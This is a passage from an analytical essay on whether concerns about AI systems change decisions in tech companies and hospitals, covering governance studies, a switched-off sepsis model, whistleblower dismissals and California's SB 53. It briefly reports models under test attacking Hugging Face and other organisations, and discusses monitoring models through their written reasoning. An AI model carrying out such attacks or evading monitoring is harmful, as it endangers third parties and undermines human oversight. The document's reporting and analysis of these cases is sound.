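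The number of sources makes it likely that the disagreement is real and widespread. However, they are anonymous, and the article does not report when anyone raised a concern with a decision-maker or how any executive answered. It is evidence of what employees think, but little evidence of whether their concerns went through the companies' formal channels. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment and one of the internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot, had openly expressed a similar worry in September, writing that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

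OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. But Anthropic did not say who had asked for the delay or how long it lasted, and the extra security may have been meant to protect the model from theft rather than to control it.

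One proposal is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and never release them. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attacks on Hugging Face and on the three organisations in Anthropic's tests support this, since they all came from models under test. Most existing reviews are also built around a public release, which would no longer happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before staff begin using a new model. However, Model 2, which Anthropic's employees were using for much of their work by August, had not been through the full set of tests that the company runs before a public release.

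## Studies of companies and hospitals that use AI

The cases at OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are unusual because they became public. Researchers have also studied ordinary organisations, where concerns about AI systems seldom become public. They have learned a lot about how staff treat review processes, but have rarely measured whether a concern changed a decision. Hospitals should be easier to study, because their staff can compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients.

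### What 161 studies measured

The review by Deng and colleagues covers research on "responsible AI", the industry's name for work to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword and followed citations until they found no new studies. Studies had to be peer-reviewed, published between 2018 and August 2025, and involve people who work with AI in industry, which excluded those confined to the public sector. Of the 161 studies included, 130 had participants from the United States and only nine had any from Asia.

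In more than 120 of the studies, researchers found that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Leaders frequently resisted when staff asked for work that would cost money or delay a launch. Staff also had to fit their evaluations into the product team's timetable, which often left time for only a superficial check.

The figure of 120 is the number of papers, not of companies or concerns. People who volunteer for interviews about responsible AI tend to care about it, and those whose advice was rejected may have more to say than those whose advice was accepted. The figure is therefore good evidence that the complaint is common, but weak evidence of how often companies reject a concern.

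Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners and found that decision-making structures commonly reacted only to outside pressure. One recommendation from their workshop was to let people at several levels of an organisation veto a project. Five years later, Deng and colleagues reported that review boards were still fairly rare and often lacked clear authority.

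The review contains more recommendations than findings about escalation. It recommends that companies decide who is responsible for outcomes and where concerns should go. One of its few findings on the subject is that data annotators, who label examples for training AI models, have few ways to object to labelling instructions they think are biased. Many work for outside vendors, so their concerns have to go through the vendor before reaching anyone who can change the instructions.

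Deng and colleagues group the findings by subject, such as awareness, roles, tools and obstacles. None of these groups covers whether a decision changed, and the review does not count the studies that measured this. Researchers also seldom saw decisions first-hand. Only three of the 161 studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people do their jobs. The interview studies had an average of 27 participants each.

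This gap matters because committees and paperwork can satisfy a regulator while leaving products much as they were, which the reviewers call "symbolic compliance". They cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's work on American employers, who responded to antidiscrimination law by adding human resources procedures that could become detached from real reform. Courts may accept such procedures as evidence that a company took care. A researcher who counts AI committees could also mistake them for evidence of care.

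### A company where staff saw nothing to report

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a study of one technology organisation, observed from April to November 2023. The organisation's governance team wrote templates, ran training, coached data scientists and checked on their progress. The researchers attended 15 meetings and working sessions and interviewed two members of that team and three data scientists. They spent about 22 hours observing and relied on notes because the organisation did not let them record.

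Most staff barely took part, despite the governance team's efforts. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings the governance team was invited to. One data scientist skipped the sections of a design template on fairness and validation, and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its assessments after the work was done, to show clients that it complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist what concerns a project might raise, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

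Escalation failed at this company because staff did not notice anything to escalate, so a hotline or a stronger review board would have made little difference. The company's records would also mislead an auditor, since a completed template listing no concerns looks the same whether the project was harmless or nobody considered whether it could cause harm.

The data scientist may have been right. Nahar and colleagues do not identify any harm the project caused, but they were struck that the data scientist answered without reflecting. They suspect that news coverage has taught practitioners to associate responsible AI with race and gender. A project that involves neither can then seem exempt, even if it puts people's privacy or safety at risk.

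The researchers concluded that better templates would not solve this and tried to make the possible harms more vivid. They used a language model to write what they call "sticky stories", short accounts of a severe and surprising harm that a practitioner's own system might cause. In one example, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift breaks down, and the one disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

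They tested the stories on 29 practitioners recruited elsewhere, most of whom were not advocates of responsible AI. Each assessed their own project using questions from Microsoft's impact assessment. Everyone did one task without stories, then another with either plain stories or sticky ones of about the same length.

| Group and task | Average minutes | Harms listed | New categories of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
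| Plain-story group, first task without stories | 7.5 | 1.46 | – |
| Plain-story group, second task with plain stories | 8.3 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Sticky-story group, first task without stories | 5.4 | 1.31 | – |
| Sticky-story group, second task with sticky stories | 16.6 | 2.31 | 1.38 |

The sticky stories added about 11 minutes to the time people spent, while the plain stories added less than one minute. Practice cannot explain the difference, because both groups had already done a first task. Participants spent some of the extra time reading, since they could ask for more stories, and one spent 31 minutes on five. But the sticky-story group also thought of more kinds of harm, which reading time alone would not produce.

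The researchers counted the harms that participants listed, but the count does not show how many were realistic, so a longer list is not necessarily a better one. In a separate test of the stories, sticky stories were more often surprising than plain ones (78 per cent against 35) but less often relevant to the system (89 per cent against 98). A dramatic story could lead people to worry about something very unlikely to happen.

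Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything in their work. Nine replied. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or setting stricter standards for labelling. The three from the plain-story group reported little or nothing.

This is the study's closest measure of a changed decision, but it is weak evidence. The respondents were reporting their own behaviour to the people who had shown them the stories, and those who had changed nothing had less reason to reply. A company could run a better test by giving the stories to a random half of its new projects and comparing the design changes each half made before release.

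### What review boards and workshops could show

Hadley and colleagues' interviews from the summer of 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, but they remain one of the few detailed accounts of review boards at work. The researchers deliberately interviewed technical staff rather than leaders, who would have known more about why a company accepted or ignored a review.

Thirteen of the 17 interviewees said the tension between responsible AI and profit was an obstacle. Six said it was difficult to hold anyone responsible, especially where the board could not refuse a project. Some boards reviewed a system several times during development and could approve it with conditions.

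Review times varied widely. At one financial firm, low-risk models could be approved almost instantly, while complex ones took two weeks to a month. At one health organisation, reviewing a tool that worked with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. A review that slow can affect decisions even if the board never refuses anything, because a team may drop a useful idea rather than wait. The board's records would not include the dropped idea.

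None of the interviewees could name a clear threshold for a board's success, although two wanted to start counting the mistakes that reviews caught. One interviewee said responsible-AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs, because ordinary performance measures do not count problems that never happened. A useful board may therefore lose its budget if it cannot show its effect.

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed a review process into a product team's work. Jarvers was the AI governance officer of a startup that makes training software for industry and has about ten people in development and related roles. Eight colleagues (three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner) attended a 90-minute workshop in November 2025. They discussed 14 requirements drawn from the European Union's AI Act and ranked possible responses by impact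 and effort. The company's products were not high-risk under the Act, so it was preparing for rules it might have to meet later.

The most concrete result was a logging tool that traces each step an AI system takes. The developers had previously relied on customers' descriptions of errors, which were often incomplete. The tool gave them a much better audit trail and helped meet the Act's logging requirement.

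However, the developers had already wanted such a tool for finding faults, so the law itself probably made little difference. An audit found that the product already met another requirement, to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The developers were much less enthusiastic about the parts of the Act that required more change: technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance. These ended up in a corner of the chart labelled "Money Pit", for high effort and low impact.

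Even after the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time and resources. Some became more positive, and one wrote of seeing governance "less like a necessary evil". But the survey came from the colleague responsible for governance, at a company small enough that everyone knew each other, which put pressure on participants to answer favourably. An outside facilitator and an academic supervisor gave some protection against bias in the research but could not remove that pressure.

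Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos also turned the agreed actions into tickets in the company's ordinary project system. These tickets could eventually provide better evidence than the survey, because someone could check a year later which ones the developers had completed and which they had dropped when a product deadline approached.

### Hospital committees

Stanford Health Care assesses AI tools under its FURM (Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models) framework. Assessors simulate how useful a tool would be, estimate whether the hospital could afford to keep it running, and examine its ethics. According to Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, the ethics team interviews eight to ten people about each tool and consults a standing panel of patients it has trained in the basics of AI.

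Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI* reports that a governance group that includes executives makes the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, can only make recommendations.

Accounts differ on which tools go through the assessment. Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI* describes it as a step before the adoption of "any new AI tool". Becker's Hospital Review reports that a separate process determines when an assessment is necessary, and that software for transcribing video meetings would not need one. The most likely explanation is that every tool gets a brief review and only the riskier ones get a full assessment. That would be sensible, but it would give whoever does the brief review a lot of power over what the committee sees.

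An early set of six assessments at Stanford covered tools that would each have affected between several dozen and tens of thousands of patients a year. Two of the six moved on to planning and implementation. That result is more informative than Microsoft's case counts, which do not include outcomes, but Stanford did not necessarily refuse the other four, since some may have been waiting for money or staff. To judge the committee's effect, outsiders would need to know what happened to each of those four tools and whether a department had already committed to buying it.

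*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes ABCDS Oversight, a programme at Duke Health in North Carolina, as having four phases separated by checkpoints. Developers first test a model on past records. In the next phase, silent evaluation, the model makes predictions about current patients, but clinicians do not see the predictions.

In a silent evaluation, staff do not see the model's warnings, so the hospital can compare its predictions with what happens when nobody acts on them. Medical AI is harder to judge once it is in use. If a model warns that a patient is likely to fall and a nurse stays close by, the warning may prevent a fall but look like a false alarm in the records.

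A hospital also needs to know how well its staff manage without a model before it adopts one. *Evaluation of ML-Based Clinical Decision Support Tool to Replace an Existing Tool* describes how Duke compared new models for falls and pressure injuries with the assessments that nurses already used. The three hospitals involved admitted an average of 5,996 patients a month. Most companies couldn't make a similar comparison for a chatbot, because they have no older method that does the same job and no agreed outcome to count.

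A committee's approval also has little value if ward staff ignore its conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* examined whether hospital nurses in Romania followed the procedure for using an AI warning system. Among other things, they had to record which tool and version they had used. On wards with none of four governance measures, 22.2 per cent of nurses followed the procedure, compared with 83.3 per cent on wards with all four.

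The difference looks impressive, but it was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors. They estimated that each extra measure multiplied the odds of following the procedure by 1.32, with a plausible range of 0.77 to 2.24. A rate of 22.2 per cent is odds of 2 to 7, so on the central estimate four measures would give

2/7 × 1.32⁴ ≈ 0.87, which is a rate of about 46 per cent.

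The same rough calculation gives about 9 per cent at the bottom of the range and 88 per cent at the top. The study therefore cannot show whether the governance measures helped a lot or did nothing.

### A sepsis model that a hospital switched off

The University of Michigan's hospital turned off an AI model in April 2020 after it began producing false alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. Epic, a medical-records software company, had developed the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The Covid-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients. Covid causes some of the same signs as sepsis, such as fever and rapid breathing, so a model trained on earlier patients could easily confuse the two.

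Wong and colleagues measured the effect at 24 American hospitals for *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. When the pandemic arrived, the number of sepsis alerts a day rose by 43 per cent, although the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Alerts per patient therefore rose to

1.43/0.65 = 2.2 times their earlier level.

The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. These figures combine several health systems, so they show the kind of change that led Michigan to act, but not the exact trigger.

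This is good evidence that monitoring changed a decision. The hospital stopped using a tool it had relied on, and the surge in alerts is enough to explain why. No lawsuit or newspaper investigation seems to have prompted the decision. It was easy to make, because every nurse on a ward could see the excess alerts and switching them off reduced the workload immediately.

The model's accuracy had been poor before the pandemic, but this was much harder for staff to see. In a second study, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 of those. It produced alerts for 6,971 stays, but only about one in eight of these (843) involved sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals are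 supposed to do before using the model.

The Michigan hospital switched the model off because it produced too many alerts. The study showing that the model missed most cases of sepsis appeared more than a year later, although the records needed for this comparison existed before April 2020. If the pandemic had not caused the surge, the hospital might have kept using the model for longer.

### Why monitoring is harder than it sounds

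Even a hospital that compares predictions with outcomes can struggle to tell a failing model from a bad month. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a month and a model that normally catches 80 per cent of them, or 16. The hospital decides to investigate whenever the model catches 12 or fewer. A sound model will fall that low by chance in about 3 per cent of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

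1 − 0.968¹² ≈ 0.32, or about one in three.

If the model has deteriorated and now catches only 60 per cent of cases, the threshold detects this in about 58 per cent of months, so the hospital has a fair chance of missing the problem in the first month, while more patients are going without a warning. A hospital with 50 such models would also have about 19 false alarms a year. Small hospitals have the hardest task because they have fewer cases to learn from.

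In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) call for methods that control such errors and need few confirmed diagnoses. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for surveillance after deployment. Hospitals can monitor a tool without a plan from its maker, so the share of tools monitored may be higher. But *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that most AI systems used in radiology lack robust performance monitoring. Radiology accounts for the largest share of approved medical AI in the United States.

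Monitoring can also lead an organisation to keep the model and change how its staff behave. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult that reviews clinicians' decisions and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda tracked visits in which clinicians left a red alert unresolved. The clinicians might have missed the alerts, seen but not read them, or disagreed with them, and each explanation called for a different response.

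Penda first reviewed the alerts and found them generally of high quality, so it treated the clinicians' inaction as the problem. It coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit and run the tool before taking the next step, so that they got its advice in time to use it. It also showed them how they compared with their colleagues, which surprised many of them.

The order of these steps mattered. A clinic that saw staff ignoring alerts and simply told them to comply could have made care worse if the staff had been right. Michigan's nurses also faced alerts that were often wrong, and pressure to obey them would have taken time away from patients. A log of ignored alerts is useful to a hospital only if someone also checks which alerts were correct.

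Health systems also abandon AI tools for other reasons. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* quotes Will Landry, the chief information officer of FMOL Health in Louisiana, who cancelled a billing tool before anyone had used it because installing it was far more complex than FMOL had been led to expect. The decision resulted from a failed installation and involved no patient monitoring.

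### Do hospitals respond better to evidence?

There are three reasons to expect concerns about AI to change more decisions in hospitals than in technology companies. Hospitals can measure outcomes, they can switch off a tool without asking its maker, and they and their clinicians may be liable if a patient comes to harm.

The research supports the first reason only in part. Hospitals have outcomes to measure, and Duke's silent evaluations show how to use them well. But the surveillance and radiology findings suggest that many hospitals never compare an AI system's output with those outcomes. Michigan's hospital also acted on the number of alerts, which a technology company could collect just as easily.

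There is better evidence that hospitals have authority over the AI tools they use. Three of the four health boards that Hadley and colleagues documented could approve or refuse a tool, but the board of the one technology company they documented could not. Stanford's governance group makes the final decision, and Michigan's hospital turned off a model built by an outside company. A hospital that buys AI also has less to lose by stopping than the company that sells it, because the hospital can go back to its earlier methods, while the developer may lose the product it depends on for income.

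Both financial boards in the same study could also refuse a model, so this authority may have more to do with regulation than with medicine. Banks and hospitals already had risk departments and a habit of asking for approval, and ten of the 17 interviewees thought that AI reviews work best when they build on these. The comparison covers only eight boards, one of them from a technology company, so it only suggests this explanation.

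The evidence on liability is the thinnest. Hadley and colleagues' interviewees mentioned it mainly as an unanswered question about who would be legally responsible if a vendor's AI caused harm. A hospital unsure of its liability might switch off a doubtful tool quickly for fear of a lawsuit, or it might avoid monitoring the tool closely because a record of known errors could help a patient's lawyers. Researchers could learn which effect is stronger by comparing hospitals that use the same model under contracts that assign liability differently.

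## Dismissals of people who raised concerns

When a company dismisses someone who has raised a concern, it also influences colleagues who have not yet raised theirs. They seldom know the details, but they know what the person objected to and that the person has gone. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns.

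### Why one dismissal affects the next concern

Researchers who study "employee voice" (speaking up) and "employee silence" (holding back) have found that whether people report a problem at work depends partly on whether they think reporting it is safe and will make a difference. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, and 34 said they had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Twelve of the 40 had feared being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, ten had thought speaking up would be futile, and nine had feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion.

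Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Staff spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to ideas, largely because they felt safer doing so. The study did not measure what happens after a dismissal, but a dismissal is strong evidence for anyone judging whether it is safe to speak up.

It can also silence many people at once. Imagine that five engineers notice the same fault and each has a 40 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

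1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

If a colleague's dismissal then lowers each engineer's chance to 10 per cent, the result is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

If only one specialist is able to notice the fault, the company's chance of hearing about it falls from 40 to 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and real colleagues influence each other's decisions to speak up, but they show why silence among a few specialists does so much harm. Managers may also not notice that reports are missing, because the incident log only gets shorter.

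### Timnit Gebru at Google

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in December 2020 is the best-known early case. Gebru co-led the company's Ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental cost and their tendency to repeat biases in the text they learn from. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and offered to agree a leaving date if Google would not meet them. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities in an email to an internal group. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and said the email to the group was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

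Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. He also said that she had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant research. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says that her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. These accounts of the review are compatible, because a manager could have approved a paper that more senior reviewers later found inadequate. Google's case is weaker on the resignation, because Gebru had offered to discuss a date for leaving and Google chose to make it that day.

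Thousands of people, including many Google employees, signed an open letter supporting Gebru, and members of Congress questioned the company. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised that her departure had led some staff to question their place there. In February 2021 Google brought its responsible AI teams together under Marian Croak, an engineering executive, and promised new procedures for sensitive departures and a clearer review process for research. The same week it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential documents out of the company. She had been searching her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

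The dispute therefore changed how Google organised and reviewed its research, but there is no public evidence that it affected how the company built or released language models, which were the subject of the paper.

AIWI documented six named cases, including Gebru's, and found that some change at the company followed in all of them. That is a much better record than that of most internal warnings in this field, but AIWI selected its cases from more than 70, and a disclosure that achieves nothing is less likely to become well known. AIWI also lists what happened to the people involved. One still works for the company they criticised. Another, Lukasz Krupski, won two legal cases after reporting safety problems at Tesla and received about £10,000, but remains unemployed. A colleague could reasonably conclude from these cases that going public works but may end a career.

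### Ryan Beiermeister and ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, which the company later postponed to 2026. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president in charge of product policy, opposed the plan. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, she also raised concerns about OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation. The company dismissed her in early January 2026.

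KFGO reports that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company also told the *Journal* that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The only public evidence of retaliation is the order of events, which is weak by itself. Senior policy staff often object to products, so almost any dismissal of one will follow an objection. To judge OpenAI's stated reason, an outsider would need to know when the colleague complained, whether Beiermeister had objected to adult mode by then, and who investigated. A company has good reason to keep such a complaint private, since publishing it could expose the person who made it. Her colleagues may therefore never learn whether the stated reason was the real one.

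In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had put adult mode, the feature Beiermeister had opposed, on hold indefinitely. Her objection may have contributed, but OpenAI was also cutting back on products outside its main business, and the plan had many critics outside the company. A launch schedule from January and a record of who reopened the question and why would help to separate these causes. If her arguments did persuade the company, it acted on them about two months after dismissing her. Staff could learn from this that even a correct or successful objection may not protect the person who made it.

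### The three researchers

The *Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni studied whether developers can rely on a model's written reasoning to monitor it, and both had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Balesni was also trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

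The three researchers' jobs required them to raise problems, and in Korbak's and Balesni's cases to discuss sensitive subjects with outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that all three had also posted publicly in September to highlight safety concerns or call for slower development. Those posts are unlikely to fully explain the dismissals. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to pace the development of frontier AI, and there is no sign that the company has dismissed the signatories as a group.

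OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini reported. It later described a pattern of misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It added that it did not dismiss employees for raising concerns, and praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas.

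The day before, researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which explained each person's conduct separately. All three also added details on social media.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply | Records that could test the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the rules as they stood | His messages to METR and the written rules on those dates |
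| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes | The IT request, the mailbox log and her message to the executive |
| Balesni | No specific reason is public | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents | His messages to managers and the documents he shared |

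Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because IT systems normally record when someone asks for access to be removed, opens an email or sends a report. If the request to remove her access came before she opened the email, and her report followed within minutes, it would be hard to call that incident a serious breach, though OpenAI may have found something else. Korbak's account is harder to test because OpenAI gave him its reason for dismissing him orally, at a meeting with its head of safety. A security guard then walked him out of the building. Without a written reason, he cannot show what the company accused him of, and outsiders cannot check whether it later changed its explanation.

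OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face when *Fortune* asked. It has not named the rules it believes the three broke, described what information they mishandled or published any part of its investigation. It could name a rule and the date it took effect without disclosing any secrets, although releasing some of the evidence would reveal the information it wanted to protect.

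The researchers' defence also has gaps. They have not published their messages, and dismissed employees have an interest in describing their own conduct favourably. They denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra models to *The Information*, a technology news site, and said the article had damaged their work with other companies. They also mentioned a rumour that one of them had shared a memo meant for the board. According to the letter, OpenAI never put this allegation to them, so if it was among the company's reasons, the three had no chance to answer it before they lost their jobs.

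### Safety work and breaches of confidence

The two sides may partly be describing the same events. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's own safeguards, and a researcher explaining the breach could easily have discussed them. He might have considered this necessary for an honest investigation, while his managers considered it an unauthorised disclosure. In that case, OpenAI's statement that it did not dismiss him for raising a concern and his statement that he lost his job for safety work could both be true.

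Korbak and colleagues wrote that internal policies were "being developed in real time" during the investigation. If OpenAI had already told Korbak in writing what he could discuss with METR, and he ignored it, the company has a reasonable case. If it set the limits only afterwards, it punished him for breaking a rule he could not have known.

In 2024, OpenAI had dismissed another researcher in comparable circumstances, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written a memo criticising its security. According to *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, the main official reason was that he had leaked information in a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner said the company told him that the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning". OpenAI told *The New York Times* that his concerns had not led to his departure.

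If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI would only have warned him for sharing the document had he not also written the memo. Similarly, the best test of the October dismissals would be how OpenAI treated employees who made similar mistakes but had not raised concerns. Many employees at a large company must occasionally open the wrong email or tell a partner too much. The charge of retaliation would be much weaker if OpenAI usually dismissed them, but if it usually gave them a warning, its treatment of three prominent safety researchers would need another explanation. Only OpenAI's personnel records would show how it usually handled such cases.

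### Whether colleagues are now afraid

The claim that OpenAI's staff are afraid is plausible, but it comes from former employees, and it is too early for anyone to have measured it. The dismissals would cause fear even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three researchers, because colleagues who do not know which rule the three broke cannot be sure that they are obeying it themselves. The cautious response is to talk less with outsiders and put less in writing. Wang told colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

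Staff had other reasons to be careful. AIWI describes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news stories with those records and find which employees had seen the leaked information. Finding leaks is a legitimate task for a security team, but the same search could identify someone who had told a journalist about a danger after managers ignored it.

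Fear may change whom people talk to rather than stop them from talking. AIWI counted 16 cases in twelve months in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists, six of them about OpenAI. In November, after the October dismissals, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke anonymously to Axios about their doubts over unreleased models. An anonymous source is better protected than a named employee but less useful to a decision-maker, who cannot ask for the evidence or check whether the person understands the system.

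### The response to the letter

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, three bodies with some responsibility for safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to bring in outside auditors as promised, to keep its models monitorable, and to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Bot Mutiny reports that a research leader said in an internal memo that OpenAI agreed with their recommendations.

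None of the three bodies has publicly replied. The Safety and Security Committee is best placed to act because it can demand reports from the company and could ask to see the investigation. It could check whether the stated reasons appear in records from before the dismissals, without having to decide whether the dismissals were fair, and publish a one-page answer without revealing confidential research. The Safety Advisory Group is in a more awkward position because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members.

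The company has acted on at least part of the first request. On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not.

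The assessors' access is much narrower than an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team has agreed limits on what it can see and may explain those limits publicly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up, but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

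OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo's assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

OpenAI has a reasonable interest in knowing what outsiders learn about its unreleased models, and an assessor who hears a rumour should give the company a chance to respond. But employees who trust management can already go to management. Those with most to gain from a confidential conversation with an assessor are the ones who fear what their managers would do if they knew. Under this rule OpenAI would find out, so some of these employees will probably not ask for such a conversation after October.

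### What the Raising Concerns Policy covers

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in January 2026, prohibits retaliation and offers internal channels such as the anonymous Integrity Line. It also confirms that employees may report to government agencies, and names the National Labor Relations Board, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general's office. Employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in a legally protected disclosure, a restriction OpenAI justified partly by the importance of its technology to US national security.

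This policy covers Beiermeister's objection to adult mode, since she raised a safety issue inside the company, but it protects her less than it appears to. OpenAI may not punish an employee for raising a concern, but it may dismiss that employee for another reason, which OpenAI says it did. Her protection therefore depends on who decides which reason was the real one. The teams that handle reports all work for the company whose motives are in question, and one of them, Security, also investigates leaks. OpenAI has not said that retaliation claims always reach the board's Audit Committee. Sending every such claim to an outside investigator who reports to the board would be a modest change and would give staff more reason to believe the result.

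Korbak's conversations with METR fit the policy less well. An outside evaluator is neither one of the company's channels nor a government agency, and OpenAI did not mention evaluators when it announced the policy. Talking to METR was part of his job, so he had permission to share some information, but how much depended on the terms of that job, which he says were still changing. If an employee went beyond those terms to explain a danger, the company could treat the disclosure as a breach of confidence.

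Under the policy OpenAI announced, an employee who thinks monitoring is inadequate has a recognised right to tell California's attorney general, but no stated right to tell METR. METR's staff could assess a technical claim about a model's reasoning in an afternoon, while the attorney general may have nobody available to do so.

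## Laws that require reporting channels and records

Since 1 January 2026, California law has protected some employees of AI developers who tell the state's attorney general about a danger. It also requires the largest developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The European Union has begun to protect people who report breaches of its AI Act, and from late 2027 it will require many AI systems to keep logs. These rules mostly cover noticing, recording and escalating a problem, and contain much less about what the decision-maker must do next.

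### The channel California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must run a reporting channel.

An employee may use the channel to report a good-faith belief that the company has broken the act, or that its activities present "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

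Board members would then hear of some concerns that now reach them only by chance, as when an OpenAI employee took Tasha McCauley aside to mention the GPT-4 test in India. The act also calls for the company to share the disclosures themselves. If courts read this literally, nobody could remove a recommendation before it reached the board, as a director at Google allegedly did with the assessment of Bard.

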